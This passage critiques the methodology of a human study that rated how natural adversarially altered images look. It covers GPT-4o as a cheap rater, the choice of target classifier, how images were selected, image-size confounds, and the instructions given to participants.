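GPT-4o's ratings of AdvPP pictures were on the "real" side of zero, while people's average rating was on the "altered" side. Yet the gap between GPT-4o's ratings of real and altered pictures was wider than people's for every attack, including AdvPP. GPT-4o rated real photographs much higher than people did, usually around 1.81, so even a picture it rated 0.5 stood out. A researcher using GPT-4o to screen a new attack would do better to compare its average ratings for altered and unaltered pictures than to count negative ratings.

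Fazlija and colleagues recommend it only as a first check. Rating 2,966 images with it cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a study with people.

### How far the result depends on the set-up

The adversarially trained target may have forced the attacks to make more drastic changes than usual, especially since most of the photographs were those it classified most confidently. The two studies of cAdv suggest how much the set-up can matter. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same main settings as SCOOTER (50 hints and four clusters), and workers took the result for the real picture 47% of the time. In SCOOTER, the average rating was −1.67, close to "definitely modified". Besides using a different target, SCOOTER gave participants instructions, practice and unlimited time.

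The objection applies more to some of the six attacks than to others. SemanticAdv and cAdv run until they fool the classifier, so a tougher target leads directly to stronger colours. Natural Color Fool, DiffAttack and ACA run for a fixed number of steps, and Natural Color Fool takes its palettes from photographs regardless of the target. All three would probably produce similar images against an ordinary network.

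Fazlija and colleagues argue that their findings are not specific to one classifier, because human ratings were almost unrelated to how many other classifiers an image fooled. But they made all those images to attack the adversarially trained network. Testing whether attacks on a weaker target look more natural would require making new images for that target and having people rate them.

Participants saw only images that had fooled the classifier, which affects the ranking. SemanticAdv succeeded on 14% of the photographs, presumably the easiest, and AdvPP on 8%, while Natural Color Fool's images include many of the difficult ones. It would be fairer to compare two attacks only on photographs where both succeeded, and Fazlija and colleagues have released the per-image ratings needed to do this. The selection does not explain any attack's failure, however, because AdvPP failed the test even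 on the images that suited it best.

Image size may also have helped people spot the altered images. Fazlija and colleagues kept the unaltered photographs at their original dimensions, but produced DiffAttack's images at 224 by 224 pixels and AdvPP's at 256 by 256. If the website showed the images without resizing them, people could have recognised the altered ones by their small size and square shape. Unaltered photographs resized in the same way would have been a useful control.

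SCOOTER's most important limit is that participants knew half their task was to find alterations. They had just studied examples, they had shown that they could spot edited pictures, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Their position was closer to a content moderator's than to that of someone casually browsing photographs. The instructions also counted any filter as a modification, so a viewer who noticed a warm tint and thought nothing of it would count against the attack. The same viewer would not count against it in Zhao and colleagues' sharing task. FilterFool used a still more lenient test, asking its panel only whether the attack's images matched ordinarily filtered ones.

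Fazlija and colleagues checked several other details of the design:

- Letting in seven more people, who had passed only four of the six practice pairs, moved cAdv's average from −1.67 to −1.65.
- Stricter rules for excluding inattentive people changed the average for altered images by about 0.015 and for real ones by about 0.04.
- Participants were young, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented, but no group by age, sex or time of day contradicted the overall result.

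These changes are tiny compared with gaps of one to three points.

SCOOTER did not test ColorFool, EdgeFool or SparseFool. There is little reason to expect ColorFool to pass, because cAdv did badly in SCOOTER and Zhao and colleagues' workers preferred cAdv to ColorFool three times out of four. SparseFool and EdgeFool may also do badly, because SCOOTER's instructions told participants to mark a picture as modified if it had defective pixels or unusually sharp edges, which are the typical faults of SparseFool and EdgeFool respectively.
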